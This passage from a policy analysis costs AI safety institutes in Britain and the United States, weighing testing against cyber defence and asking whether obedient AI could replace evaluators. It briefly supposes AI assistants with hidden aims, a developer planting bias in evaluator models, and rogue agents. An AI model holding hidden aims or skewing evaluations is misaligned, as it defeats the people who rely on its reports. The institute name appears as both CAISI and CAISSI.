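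The benefits to buyers could be large relative to a small institute's budget. In the earlier example of 30 departments testing the same model, one central test saved £5.8 million, and two such savings a year would more than cover CAISSI's appropriation. But this assumes that the departments would otherwise have paid for their own tests. Most would probably have bought the model untested, in which case the benefit is whatever harm the central test prevents.

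A small threshold can also make almost any programme look worthwhile, so supporters should say how a test would lead to a prevented attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a new model makes a $10 billion attack possible. A $10 million institute has a 50% chance of spotting the danger in time, defenders have a 40% chance of acting on the warning, and their action has a 30% chance of stopping the attack. The institute then cuts the yearly chance by

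5% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3 points,

which is worth $30 million. Suppose that an $84 million institute would raise those three chances to 75%, 60% and 40%. It would cut the yearly chance by 0.9 points, worth $90 million, so it would also pay for itself. But the additional $74 million would buy only 0.6 points, worth $60 million. The government would do better to keep the small institute, or to pay for something in between. Congress should therefore ask what each increase would add, which IFP's estimate doesn't show.

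These figures easily justify CAISI's $10 million even if there is no misalignment risk, and they probably justify the $20 million in the House bill too. The case for $84 million is much closer. It depends on whether a larger staff would produce warnings that defenders act on, and there is little public evidence that it would.

AISI's budget is harder to justify because much of the harm it might prevent would happen abroad. If the British government counts the whole $10 billion loss, AISI must cut the probability of that loss by 0.89 percentage points to justify its £66 million. If only a tenth of the damage fell in Britain and ministers counted only that, the cut would have to be 8.9 points. Ministers may reasonably value their allies' safety, or expect intelligence and access in return. But Britain is paying to test mostly American models, which also protects Americans, while the United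 States spends about a ninth as much.

### Could obedient AI replace the experts?

If alignment is easy, a government could ask a very capable model to do what AISI's staff do now. The model would write tests, read the results and report honestly on them, perhaps for a few pounds an hour. Evaluators already use models to read more transcripts than any team of people could.

If AI halved the staff that IFP wants for building and running evaluations, it would save about $19 million in staff costs and nearly $6 million in other costs that rise with them. Some of that money would go to computing power. Savings in ordinary government work are modest so far. DSIT reports that 57% of its own staff say AI tools save them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. An hour is less than 3% of a 37-hour week, though specialists who write software may save much more.

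A government would still need people to instruct an AI adviser and to get it access to what it must examine. An obedient adviser answers the question it is given. A minister who asks for the best arguments for releasing a product will get them, and may never learn that she should have asked how easily users could retrain it. Even a brilliant AI evaluator cannot examine an unreleased model that its developer won't hand over, or read secret intelligence until an official allows it.

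Finally, somebody has to check the models' work, because obedient models still make mistakes and their makers have interests of their own. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. A laboratory looking for dangerous pathogens may lose little by accepting the credits, but the same arrangement would be a poor one for AISI. An institute that relied on free OpenAI models to judge OpenAI's products would have no good way to notice a bias the company had planted, and the company could withdraw the credits after a harsh report.

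Cheap AI expertise is therefore a good reason to expect the same amount of testing to need fewer staff. It doesn't justify cutting the staff entirely, and it may even justify more testing, since a test that costs a tenth as much is worth running on more models.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Money for cyber defence can repair a hospital's computers, which testing a model doesn't do. It protects people whichever model an attacker uses, including one from a foreign developer that never agreed to give early access. Disease surveillance would help against a natural epidemic as well as a deliberate one. These programmes also don't need AI companies' cooperation, so they are safer investments than testing.

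The British government has put most of its new money into them. The autumn 2026 package includes at least £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including the new laboratory;
- £120 million for AISI;
- £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
- £60 million for the first phase of a national "cyber shield".

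Bodies other than AISI get 71% of the £415 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. If the unit takes over work AISI does now, some of AISI's increase will be harder to justify.

Testing can still be worth paying for if it shows where the defences should go. Suppose a government has £100 million to protect either hospitals or water companies from the next generation of hacking tools. Protecting the right one prevents £300 million of damage, and protecting the wrong one prevents £50 million. If officials would choose correctly half the time without a test, and a test raises that to 80%, the test is worth £75 million (0.3 × £250 million). If they would already choose correctly 95% of the time, and the test raises that to 97%, it is worth only £5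 million. Testing is therefore most valuable while officials are unsure what new models can do, and a government that already knows which hospitals have broken defences should fix them before paying for tests.

The case for giving the money to statistics offices instead is weaker because they need so little of it. The Treasury has set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, less than a sixth of AISI's current budget.

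In the United States, the center may compete for money with the rest of NIST. IFP suggests funding it from NIST's laboratories, which have about $1.1 billion a year, roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $84 million this way would take almost a tenth of the flexible money. The laboratories do the kind of measurement work that produced the encryption standard, so the transfer could easily do more harm than good.

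### What would each budget look like?

Only a government that knew alignment was easy could save the money it now spends on alignment work.

An invented division of AISI's £66 million gives an idea of how large the saving might be.

| | Easy but unverified | Known to be easy |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | £15 million | £0 |
| Misuse, social effects and resilience | £20 million | £20 million |
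| Shared costs | £31 million | £26 million |
| Total | £66 million | £46 million |

Shared costs fall by only £5 million because the remaining teams still need most of the computers, clearances and agreements. To justify a budget of £46 million, or about $62 million, AISI would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.62 percentage points a year instead of 0.89.

The gap would probably grow. A government that knew its models were aligned could give them more of the remaining work. If this saved a quarter of the £46 million, the budget would fall to about £35 million. Without that knowledge, the institute would need people or independent models to check its AI assistants for hidden aims. CAISSI's $10 million would hardly change in either case.

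On these figures, not knowing that alignment is easy costs Britain £20 million to £31 million a year. Some of the £15 million for alignment work funds research that could end this uncertainty. In a world where alignment is easy, a year of that research would pay for itself if it reliably established this even one year sooner. It would not need to prevent any harm from a misaligned model.
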